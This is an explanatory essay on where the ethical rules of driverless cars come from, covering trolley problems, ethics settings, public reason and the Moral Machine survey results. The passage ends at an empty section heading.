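# Where the ethical rules of driverless cars come from, and whether the public must understand their origins to accept them

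## What an ethical rule in a driverless car is

A driverless car, or autonomous vehicle, is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set conditions. The software has to handle choices that human drivers mostly make by habit, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how closely to follow the car ahead. It also needs a response for when a collision looks unavoidable. Each of these choices changes how likely particular people are to get hurt, so each contains an ethical rule, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

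In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) made the testable claim that consumers will switch to driverless cars, and the wider public will put up with them in traffic, only if both groups "understand the origins of the ethical principles" that the software follows. The team had just collected almost 40 million answers from an online platform that asked visitors whom a car should spare in a crash, and the claim helped to explain why they had asked the public. They argued that engineers and ethicists could not settle the principles alone, because citizens who disliked the result could refuse the cars.

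Awad and colleagues restate their claim "in other words" by saying that agreement among ethicists would be useless if citizens disagreed with the solution. This changes the claim slightly, because disagreeing with a rule is different from not knowing where it came from. People ride in lifts every day without knowing who wrote the safety rules for them, and a person can know who wrote a rule and still reject it.

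### The evidence behind the 2018 sentence

The sentence has one citation, number 10 in the paper's reference list. It is to *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, a short 2017 commentary by three members of the same team, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan. The commentary contains no new data. It starts with an American Automobile Association poll in which 78% of Americans feared riding in an autonomous vehicle and 19% said they would trust one. It then draws on earlier studies to describe three obstacles to trust: the ethical dilemmas, the public's tendency to overreact to crashes, and the opacity of the software.

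Opacity comes closest to the claim about origins. Shariff and colleagues describe trust as being comfortable with making oneself vulnerable to something else, and argue that people are comfortable only when they can predict and understand how that thing will behave. Rahwan gave the same reason in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, where he called predictability one of the preconditions of trust. This argument concerns how the car behaves, not who chose its rules or by what right. Shariff and colleagues also say that full transparency may be "neither possible nor optimal", since programmers cannot always trace the decisions of software that learns, and too much explanation can make a passenger more anxious. The citation therefore offers an argument for a related claim, but no data for the claim about origins.

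The remaining hypothesis has two parts. One is that the rules have origins that a person could find out. A rule's origin here means who chose it, how and why. A minimum passing distance has a clear origin if a parliament voted for it after a public consultation. A rule also has an origin if an engineer adjusted a number until the test drives felt smooth, but an outsider would have trouble finding it.

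The other part is that knowing the origin affects acceptance. Acceptance can mean willingness to buy or ride in a driverless car, willingness to share the road with one, or support for a policy. The 2018 sentence mentions consumers and the wider public, which covers the first two. Support for a policy needs separate treatment because people's answers to these questions are not always consistent. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reports experiments in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, but preferred not to ride in them and disapproved of regulations that would enforce the rule.

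### How values get into the software

Driving software has three jobs: perception, prediction and planning (AI Engineer, 2025, summarising a talk on the software of the robotaxi company Waymo). In perception, the software combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to identify what is around the car, such as a lorry or a cyclist, and the position and speed of each. In prediction, it estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. In planning, a part of the software called the planner selects a path and turns it into steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version in which neural networks produce the path and a separate layer of software checks it before the car follows it.

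A value judgement can enter this process as a written rule, a numerical weight, a legal limit or a training example. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a Google patent, shows all four in the routine task of choosing where in its lane a car should drive. The software first identifies every object near the road. For each object, it estimates when the car will be alongside and assigns a sideways distance to keep. If the road is too narrow to keep every distance, the software ranks them and adjusts the path. The patent is old and does not prove what any car runs today, but it sets out the choices unusually clearly.

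The patent's written rule concerns pedestrians. The designers can make the distance to a pedestrian a hard constraint, which the planner may never break. They can make the distance to a guard rail or a small vehicle a soft constraint, which the planner may break when space runs out.

The car uses weights when two objects compete for the same space. Dolgov and Urmson give the example of a fast motorcycle approaching on one side and a bridge pillar on the other. The motorcycle gets the larger weight and the wider gap because its movement is uncertain, while the pillar will not move sideways. Elsewhere in the patent, cyclists and pedestrians get extra room because a collision would hurt them more, which is closer to a moral reason.

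The law leaves a good deal to interpretation, even though legal limits seem the simplest case because the planner only has to obey speed limits and the official guidance on safe distances. *Risk Management*, a lecture by a transport engineer (Goodall, 2017), considers the doctrine that a driver must be able to stop within the distance he or she can see. Whoever decides how strictly to read this doctrine trades a margin of safety against the capacity of the road. A strict reading leads to gaps of 2.21 to 2.63 seconds between vehicles and a flow of 1,367 vehicles per lane per hour. A looser reading shrinks the gaps to between 0.29 and 0.88 seconds and triples the flow to 4,108.

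Training on human driving matters more now than it did in 2013, when the patent offered imitation of human drivers as one way to set the distances. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at the carmaker Tesla, told a conference that the company gave up its older modular code partly because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla now trains a single neural network on examples of driving. The news site Teslarati reports that one of Elluswamy's examples is whether to drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid it. Elluswamy argues that a network trained on human driving learns values in line with human ones. But people don't always drive according to their values. Clips of drivers squeezing past cyclists also become training data unless someone removes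 them, and deciding to remove them is a value judgement.

Waymo also trains its software in simulation, with rewards and penalties for what the simulated car does. Engineers still have to decide which actions to penalize. The company's early training data came largely from human drivers, but its newer data comes increasingly from its own cars, which have now driven far more miles on their own than people drove to collect data for them.

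### Crash dilemmas and ordinary risk

Public debate has focused on the crash dilemma, a situation in which every available manoeuvre harms someone. Nobody knows how often these dilemmas occur. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die cannot report whether they faced one, and that survivors may not have noticed. They argue that society has to agree on the answer beforehand, however rare the dilemma is. They also acknowledge that harm is more often possible than inevitable, and that in those cases cars will have to divide the risk among the people on the road.

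This division is the risk distribution, meaning how a car's ordinary driving spreads the chance of harm among its occupants and bystanders (anyone outside the car who bears some of its risk). Goodall finds it in the most routine parts of driving. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.7 metres of room to move sideways, and any position it takes puts it a little closer to somebody. Braking raises a similar question. In the 19 months before February 2016, another vehicle hit the car from behind in 7 of the 12 crashes involving Google's test cars. Software could take the vehicle behind into account when braking, but its designers would first have to decide how much weight to give the safety of a driver who follows too closely compared with that of their own passengers.

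*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group for the European Commission, treats dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management" because it may be hard to pinpoint when a car stops managing risks and enters a real dilemma. The group would therefore judge the car's behaviour over the whole sequence that led to the crash.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a car's position in its lane can matter. The car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, and for simplicity only the cyclist and the car's occupants are in danger.

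| Position of the car | Cyclist deaths per billion passes | Occupant deaths per billion passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Nearer the lorry | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Moving towards the lorry saves one life in every billion passes but doubles the risk to the occupants. Better sensors or more crash data could make these numbers more exact, but they could not show whether the occupants ought to accept the extra risk for the cyclist's sake. A designer who keeps the car in the middle of the lane has decided that they should not have to, even though that position may look neutral.

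A utilitarian rule is an instruction to choose the manoeuvre with the least total harm, whoever suffers it, and here it moves the car towards the lorry. A self-protective rule is an instruction to put the occupants' safety first, and it keeps the car in the middle of the lane. Rules between these two can give the occupants' safety some extra weight. Suppose the software counts an occupant's death as *w* times as bad as a cyclist's. The middle of the lane has a harm score of 3 + *w*, and the position nearer the lorry has a score of 1 + 2*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 2, so the car stays in the middle if *w* is higher and moves towards the lorry if it is lower. A car with a weight of 1.5 therefore favours its occupants but, in this case, drives exactly as a utilitarian car would. Shariff and colleagues think regulators are unlikely to allow the most self-protective rule, under which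 a car would never harm its passengers, however small the danger to them and however large the risk to others.

Manufacturers have a reason to favour their customers. *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, a Behavioral Scientist essay by a member of the Moral Machine team, places a car between a truck and a cyclist, and then imagines the records of two models after millions of miles. Cyclists make up 80% of the deaths linked to car A, and the car's own passengers make up 20%; for car B the shares are reversed. Its author expects car A to sell better. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes the same incentive and warns that it could leave weaker road users with more of the risk. A buyer or regulator would also need to know the total number of deaths, since car B might kill more people than car A, or far fewer.

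Simulations suggest that the kind of trade shown in the table is realistic, though its size may not be. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested a planner in 683 traffic scenarios. When the planner gave equal weight to risk estimated from the car's perspective and from the other road users' perspectives, the car took on 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than when the planner considered only the car's perspective, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3%. A version that considered only the other road users' perspectives did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The percentages cannot be converted into lives, because "risk" in this study is the software's estimate of how severe a collision would be, weighted by its likelihood, and the other vehicles did not react to the car.

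### Five places a rule could come from

Someone could derive the rule for the cyclist and the lorry from a general philosophical principle, such as equal concern for every life. The rule could also come from public preferences, which researchers can measure with surveys, although the essay in Behavioral Scientist warns that the Moral Machine's results are not meant as instructions to programmers. Governments and expert commissions put rules into official documents. Awad and colleagues described the German ethics commission's 2017 report as the first official guidance on the ethical choices of driverless cars. Engineers set rules when they balance safety against speed and comfort, and Tolksdorf and colleagues write that this balancing now falls mainly on the designer. Thousands of human drivers can also set a rule without knowing it, when a network learns from data on their driving.

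## Philosophical arguments over the rule and who may choose it

Anyone who tries to derive a driverless car's rule from philosophy soon encounters the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments about killing one person to save several.

### From a runaway tram to a car

The original case appears in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The driver of a runaway tram must choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot compares the driver with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who committed it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Both the driver and the judge can save five people by killing one. Most people think the driver should steer towards the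 one man but are appalled by the idea of framing someone, and Foot wanted to know what justifies the difference.

One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee even though it would be wrong to aim at it. The judge needs the innocent person to die, whereas the driver would achieve his aim even if the man on the track survived. Foot had once found this convincing but came to prefer an explanation based on negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, and positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody either way, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help five others, and the duty to help is usually weaker than the duty not to injure.

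In later versions, a bystander makes the decision. In one case, the bystander can pull a switch to send the trolley towards one person, and in another, push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it. Most people accept pulling the switch and reject pushing the man. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm use the name "trolley problem" for the task of explaining such judgements, rather than for any single case. Nyholm (2023) writes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Kamm had imagined a self-driving ambulance by 1996. Its programmers had to decide in advance whether it would ever run into pedestrians to get dying patients to hospital. Newspapers began making the comparison with real cars around 2015.

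In most trolley cases the person deciding is in no danger, whereas a driverless car's passenger is usually one of the people at risk and may have paid for the software. Researchers have also used the driverless-car cases differently. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, points out that philosophers compare two similar cases to find a principle that explains both, while the Moral Machine researchers present each case separately and treat people's answers as data.

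### Objections to the comparison

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, test the comparison with their own case. A heavy truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads towards a car carrying five passengers. A head-on collision would kill all five, and the car can avoid it only by swerving onto the pavement, where it would kill an elderly pedestrian.

The case looks like Foot's tram, but the car's software would have to estimate almost everything the description takes for granted, including the truck's weight, how slippery the road is, and whether the truck's driver will brake or steer back at the last moment. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump out of the way. Nyholm and Smids argue that this uncertainty changes the moral question, because many people who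 would refuse to kill the pedestrian for certain might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five passengers. A utilitarian would swerve in both cases, since even one certain death is fewer than five. Everyone else needs to explain where between 1% and 100% the risk becomes too high, and trolley cases don't help with that because every outcome in them is certain.

A tram driver also has only seconds to decide and acts alone, while the people who decide how a car will behave have months or years. They can include engineers, lawyers, carmakers and ordinary citizens, who have to reach an agreement and may consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids credit a reviewer with suggesting that the two situations may call for different principles: minimising expected deaths can be a sensible aim for people planning ahead, even if it is a poor standard for judging what a driver did in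 an emergency. When a group negotiates a rule in advance, someone can also record the rule's origins, including who took part and what reasons they gave, whereas a driver's split-second reaction leaves no such record.

Nyholm and Smids also object that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Philosophy teachers usually tell students to ignore whether the person at the switch would go to prison, but after a real crash somebody has to answer for the death. Nyholm reports that Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both argue that a person whose recklessness causes an emergency may have to bear more of the risk than people who were careful. Trolley cases cannot test this idea, because the people on the tracks are all equally innocent.

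Himmelreich doubts that a car could get into a true trolley case, which requires both a collision the car cannot avoid and enough control to choose the victim. At low speed a car might have time to choose, but its occupants would probably survive hitting a wall, so it would not have to choose between deaths. At a speed high enough to kill the occupants, the car may have no time to steer. Himmelreich acknowledges that this worry depends on engineering facts, and rejects the simpler complaint that dilemmas are rare, since rare events do happen if cars drive far enough. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) uses research on vehicle dynamics to argue that the car's best response in all such cases is an emergency stop. Even if that is right, it settles only what the car should do in the last seconds, and someone still has to decide how fast it should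 drive and how much room it should leave before then.

Himmelreich would rather discuss decisions such as how fast a car should approach a pedestrian crossing that it cannot see clearly. A human driver slows down by feel, but software needs a more exact rule, which then applies to every car that runs the software, at every crossing of that kind. Across a fleet, small differences in speed add up to deaths and injuries. Slower cars also hold up traffic, so someone has to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

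Copying human drivers does not avoid the decision, because research that Himmelreich cites suggests that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when they yield to pedestrians. Under American liability law, the damages for a death depend partly on the income that the victim's family has lost, so a manufacturer that wants to limit its costs has a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. A trolley case would be unlikely to reveal this. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* also calls for more attention to ordinary driving, especially for networks that learn by imitation, and proposes the practical judgement of a good driver as the model.

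In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues (2020) think that trolley cases are too contrived to be of practical use, and that neither engineers nor policymakers should rely on them. This goes further than Himmelreich, who still sees a limited use for such cases.

### What the defenders say

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that trolley cases would be useful even if driverless cars never met one. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law helps physicists because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Similarly, a simplified case can show whether one feature of an action matters morally when the others stay the same.

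De Freitas and colleagues remark that the main safety goal of any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling replies with an example in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake, and the motorcyclist would hit and kill the pedestrians, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If avoiding harm is all that matters, the car must accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, because killing someone is worse than letting people die, which is close to Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties. The example is a weaker reply than it looks, since a main safety goal need not be the only thing that matters morally. It does count against a strictly utilitarian rule, at least for people who share Keeling's intuition.

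Keeling answers the objection about uncertainty with the standard model of decisions under risk. The software lists the ways a situation could turn out and gives each a probability. It then scores an action by multiplying the moral value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

score = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

Each *p* is a probability and each *u* is the moral value of an outcome. Sensors and crash statistics help estimate the probabilities, but somebody has to choose the values, such as whether a death the car causes is worse than one it fails to prevent. Keeling argues that trolley cases help with this choice, and that the choice is the same whether or not the outcomes are certain.

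This reply works only if people can settle the values first and add the probabilities afterwards. Himmelreich thinks it is unclear whether principles for cases where the outcome is certain also apply where it is uncertain. Take the belief that killing an innocent person is always wrong. If the software gives such a killing an infinitely negative value, the car can never drive, since every trip carries some chance of killing someone. If the value is finite, a large enough benefit will outweigh it, so the software no longer treats such a killing as always wrong.

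Critics therefore have a good argument against using trolley cases as a model of driving, but a weaker one against using them to test principles. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* rightly argues that a case is not useless just because it is unrealistic. Critics have to identify a difference between trolley cases and real crashes that prevents people from drawing conclusions about the crashes. Nyholm, an early critic of the comparison, now recommends trolley cases as one method among several.

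### Who gets to choose

At the Paris motor show in 2016, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo told an interviewer that the company's driverless cars would always put the people inside first. After an outcry, he retracted the statement, and the company said it had not decided. Nyholm's account suggests that Mercedes found it safer to leave the decision to regulators and other officials. People may have objected to the rule itself, to a carmaker choosing it, or to both.

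Himmelreich considers the choice of a crash rule a political question. Moral philosophy is about how an individual should act, while political philosophy is about how people who disagree about that can live under shared arrangements. People disagree deeply about crash dilemmas, and better arguments about the trolley problem are unlikely to change that, so society needs an acceptable way to decide. Moral argument still has a place, because people negotiating a compromise need reasons for their positions.

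One way to handle disagreement is to let each person decide. An ethics setting, the adjustable part of a car's rule, is personal if the user chooses it and mandatory if it is the same for everyone. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose a personal setting in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). Users could turn the knob one way to favour other people or the other way to favour the car's occupants, and the middle position would count everyone equally. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, the user would choose *w*, the weight of an occupant's death relative to a cyclist's, and the middle position would set it to 1. The user would have to make the ethical choice, and the manufacturer would have to make sure the car followed it.

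Human drivers already decide how much danger to accept for a stranger's sake, and the knob would preserve some of that freedom. It would also make the origin of the rule clear to the person who set it. Cyclists and pedestrians would be worse informed, because each passing car might follow a different rule and they could not tell which.

Nyholm and Smids expect different settings to make cars harder to coordinate and traffic less safe. They add that giving owners the choice is itself a decision that everyone affected would have to agree on. Himmelreich extends the question to everyday driving, where a passenger who is late for a meeting might pay for a faster trip through traffic. Some driving software on sale already offers a choice of driving styles.

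### The case for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017) that personal ethics settings would probably leave people worse off by their own standards, because the settings would create a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all choose selfishly than when all cooperate.

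The invented numbers from the cyclist and lorry example can illustrate this. Suppose Anna and Ben each own a driverless car and a bicycle. Anna's car passes Ben on his bicycle as often as Ben's car passes Anna on hers. As before, a self-protective car stays in the middle of the lane (1 occupant death and 3 cyclist deaths per billion passes), while a utilitarian car moves towards the lorry (2 occupant deaths and 1 cyclist death). The table adds up each person's risk over a billion passes in the car and a billion on the bicycle.

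| | Ben's car is utilitarian | Ben's car is self-protective |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's car is utilitarian | Anna 3, Ben 3 | Anna 5, Ben 2 |
| Anna's car is self-protective | Anna 2, Ben 5 | Anna 4, Ben 4 |

If Ben's car is utilitarian, Anna can cut her own risk from 3 to 2 by choosing the self-protective setting. If Ben's car is self-protective, she can cut it from 5 to 4. She is safer with the self-protective setting either way, and so is Ben. They both choose it and end up with a risk of 4, although each would have had a risk of 3 if both had chosen the utilitarian setting. Each of them therefore has a selfish reason to vote for a law that makes the utilitarian setting mandatory.

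Whether a person gains from the law depends on how often they cycle. Let *s* be the share of passes in which a person is the cyclist. If every car is self-protective, that person's risk per billion passes is (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 3, or 1 + 2*s*. If every car is utilitarian, the risk is (1 − *s*) × 2 + *s* × 1, or 2 − *s*. The utilitarian setting is therefore safer for anyone who is the cyclist in more than a third of passes. Anna and Ben are each the cyclist in half of their passes, so both gain from the law. Someone who never cycles faces a risk of 2 with the law and 1 without it, and would need a reason other than self-interest to support it.

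The table also assumes that Anna cares only about her own survival. The self-protective setting lowers her risk by 1 death per billion and raises Ben's by 2, so if she valued his life at more than half her own, she would choose the utilitarian setting without any law. But parents with children in the car might be more protective than the table assumes. Two people who met every day might also agree on their settings, but millions of strangers who cannot see one another's settings probably could not, so the trap is more realistic for a whole country than for Anna and Ben. People would also have to remain willing to use the cars under the law, and experiments on buying intentions cast some doubt on whether they would.

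Even if all the assumptions hold, the prisoner's dilemma supports only a common limit on how far cars may favour their occupants. That limit could allow some favouritism, so it need not be the utilitarian rule. In this example the car moves towards the lorry at any *w* below 2, so a mandatory weight of 1.5 would protect Anna and Ben just as well as the utilitarian rule would.

The two systems could therefore be combined, with a regulator setting a default and users changing it within limits. The regulator could set *w* at 1, for instance, and let users choose anything from 0.5 to 1.5. None of these choices would put the cyclist beside the lorry in more danger. On another street, where the risks were different, the car might change its path at a weight of 1.2, and a user's choice within the same limits could lead to a cyclist's death. The case for the hybrid draws on research into choice architecture,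 or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People tend to keep default settings, so most cars would probably follow the regulator's choice, while users with strong convictions could move some way from it. The regulator would still make most of the decision by setting the default and the limits.

### Justifying a rule to people who disagree

A mandatory setting affects people who never chose it, including pedestrians who will never own a car. Many liberal philosophers hold that a government may impose such a rule only if it can give reasons that people with different moral and religious views could reasonably accept. John Rawls developed this idea, called public reason, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which Himmelreich cites for the political approach.

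The argument starts from the fact that free people can reach different moral views without being foolish or wicked. A government that sets a rule for how cars divide risk uses its power over all of these people, and some of them will die because of the rule. If its only justification is that a disputed moral theory is true, the government imposes the rule on people who reject that theory without giving them a reason to accept it.

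It is therefore better to justify a rule by arguing that it makes nearly everyone on the road safer, because a Catholic, a follower of Kant and a utilitarian could each accept that argument for their own reasons. Rawls calls this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Arguing that utilitarianism is correct is not enough, and arguing that most people prefer the rule may not be either, since a majority can prefer something unfair to a minority.

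People who never cycle are a harder case. The utilitarian setting doubles their risk from 1 to 2, so they have a real complaint. But the self-protective setting would triple the risk for people who only cycle, from 1 to 3, and it is difficult to see why the car users' complaint should outweigh theirs.

Some philosophers would resist this use of public reason. Rawls meant the requirement mainly for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and a car's position in its lane may seem too technical to count. But the rule determines who bears a risk of death, so it is more than a technical detail to them. A more serious problem is that every available rule may be open to a reasonable objection from someone. The car has to do something, so people may only be able to ask for the rule that is easiest to justify to those it disadvantages.

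Public reason requires justifications to be public in some form, because nobody can assess one that a company or a ministry keeps secret. But in its 2018 sentence the Moral Machine team also asked for understanding, and a justification can be public without everyone understanding it. Rawls wanted the full justification of a society's principles to be publicly available, but did not require every citizen to study it. The same standard seems right for cars. If each person had to understand a rule before it became legitimate, anyone who was not interested could block it, and few existing laws would be legitimate.

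Making a justification available is still demanding. Even if a company published every weight in its planner, most readers could not work out how its cars treat cyclists. Somebody would have to state the rule in ordinary language, give the reasons for it and name the body that chose it. Cycling groups, journalists and courts could then challenge the rule on behalf of people who had never read it. A learned driving policy, which is driving behaviour a neural network learns from examples or feedback, is harder to justify because nobody wrote the rule down. Its developer could still publish how the car divides risk in tests and explain why that result is acceptable.

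This is the strongest moral case for telling the public where the rules come from, and it does not depend on sales. The government would owe cyclists a justification for imposing a rule on them even if every customer were happy to buy a car without asking about the rule, or if publishing it drove customers away.

Argument can rule out a secret mandate, or show that a principle has consequences its supporters would reject. It cannot show whether *w* should be 1 or 1.5, because reasonable people can weigh the same complaints differently. It also cannot establish how many people cycle often enough to gain from a utilitarian setting, which requires travel surveys and crash data. People may also refuse to use cars whose rules they dislike, however good the arguments for those rules are. *The Moral Psychology of AI* calls this the "ethical opt-out".

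## Surveys of what people think the car should do

Even if argument cannot settle how much weight a car should give its occupants, researchers can ask people what they would choose. The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, the online platform behind the 2018 sentence about origins. It is a choice experiment, a survey that varies several features at random so that researchers can infer from people's choices how much each feature mattered to them.

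### How the Moral Machine worked

Awad and colleagues opened the platform in June 2016 and later translated it from English into nine other languages. It collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car that was about to kill somebody, for instance because its brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included babies, pregnant women, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets.

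Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were two each on the characters' age, gender, physical fitness, social status, number and species. In those 12, the software also randomly chose which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, these nine factors gave about 26 million possible dilemmas.

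The random mixing matters because a single choice is ambiguous. Someone who spares a girl crossing on green rather than an old man crossing on red may care about age, gender or the law. Over millions of choices, the girl crosses legally as often as illegally, so the influence of the law averages out and that of age remains.

### Reading the results

The team measures that influence with the average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that people spare the younger characters minus the probability that they spare the older ones, averaged over all the other factors. In the invented example below, 200 people each judge one dilemma between a young person and an old one.

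| | Spare the young person | Spare the old person |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course kills the old person | 80 | 20 |
| Staying on course kills the young person | 70 | 30 |

Of the 200 people, 150 (75%) spare the young person and 50 (25%) spare the old one, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same answers give the effect of staying on course. In the first row 80 people let the car carry on, and in the second row 30 do, for a total of 110 (55%). The other 90 (45%) make it swerve, so the effect is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

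*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all the real effects, which range from very large to almost zero.

| Preference | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Younger over older | 0.49 |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
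| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.49 means that people spared the younger characters in about three out of four dilemmas that set young against old. The share of people who think cars should favour the young could be different, because the average would be the same whether a quarter of visitors always spared the old and the rest never did, or every visitor spared them a quarter of the time.

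The effects also cannot be used to set the weight *w* in the example of the cyclist and the lorry. The 0.10 for pedestrians means that people leaned slightly towards sparing those outside the car, but it does not measure how many occupants' deaths they would accept to prevent one pedestrian's.

Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed an effect or changed one by as much as 0.1. For example, male and female visitors both spared women more often than men, but male visitors did so by a smaller margin.

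### Differences between countries

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the nine effects across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped the countries with the most similar patterns, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster is mostly Latin America, together with France and some territories with French influence.

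The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and much stronger in the Southern cluster. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit characters, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The same clusters appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures, so translation does not explain the pattern. The clusters are based on comparisons between countries, so a low score for sparing the young does not necessarily mean that people there preferred to spare the old.

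Some of the differences correlate with wider features of a society. People in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group, while those in collectivistic countries, which put more emphasis on respect for elders, had a weaker preference for saving the young. People from richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, people favoured high-status characters more.

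Awad and colleagues treat these links as evidence that the game measured something real, and say they did not try to establish causes. But the link with inequality is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the results into rules. If people in unequal countries spare the executive over the homeless man because they see the poor treated badly every day, a car designed to follow their preferences would also treat the poor badly.

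### Who answered, and about what

Visitors found the site because it went viral, and those who enjoyed it stayed. Nobody selected them to represent their countries, and a huge sample reduces random error but not this kind of bias. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but say that representative samples in so many countries, with nine factors to test, would have been close to impossible. They add that their visitors probably resemble the internet-connected people who will adopt driverless cars first. That offers some reassurance about the views of buyers, but less about those of pedestrians who will have to share the road with the cars and may never have visited the site.

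The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. Visitors knew exactly who would die and who was old, pregnant or a criminal. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. This leaves Nyholm and Smids's objection about uncertainty unanswered, so the results offer little guidance on how to share risk in ordinary driving. The visitors were also judging strangers, at a time when hardly anyone had encountered a driverless car, and the team expects that preferences may change once the victims are real, named people.

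### What happens when people can ask for equal treatment

A visitor to the Moral Machine could not answer that a person's age or gender should make no difference. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this had produced some of the results. They randomly divided 2,352 people in Britain and the United States into two groups and asked both how designers should program driverless cars. One group had to choose, for instance, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally.

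The group without the extra option gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, with 87.7% choosing to save women over men. In the group with it, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. The share who would save children over elderly people was 96.1% without the option and 22.2% with it. Even the preference for saving more lives was lower, falling from almost unanimous without the option to 60% with it.

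In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published with the critique, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording of the options. Only the first two told people that the car would kill somebody. They suggest that the third could have said, just as accurately, that the car should "indiscriminately kill" children and elderly people, which sounds far less attractive. They have a point. When Bigman and Gray reworded the option for 843 Americans to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 81.6% now wanted it to save the larger group, and a narrow majority (53.1%) wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law.

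In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger, while the other's also depended on who those people were. Nine in ten chose the first car.

The Moral Machine team had its own unpublished data on this question. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with a slider for each factor and set how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians against passengers, but not for species, number, age or legality, so the preferences for those four remained when people used the sliders. The most common setting for social status was also the midpoint, although the same people's choices in the dilemmas had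 favoured high-status characters by a wide margin. Awad and colleagues concede that the dilemmas may have picked up a bias on status that people would be unhappy to see in a car.

The large number of users makes the slider evidence look stronger than it is. The software preset each slider to match the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves. The users were also the same self-selected visitors as before.

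### What "equal" would mean on the road

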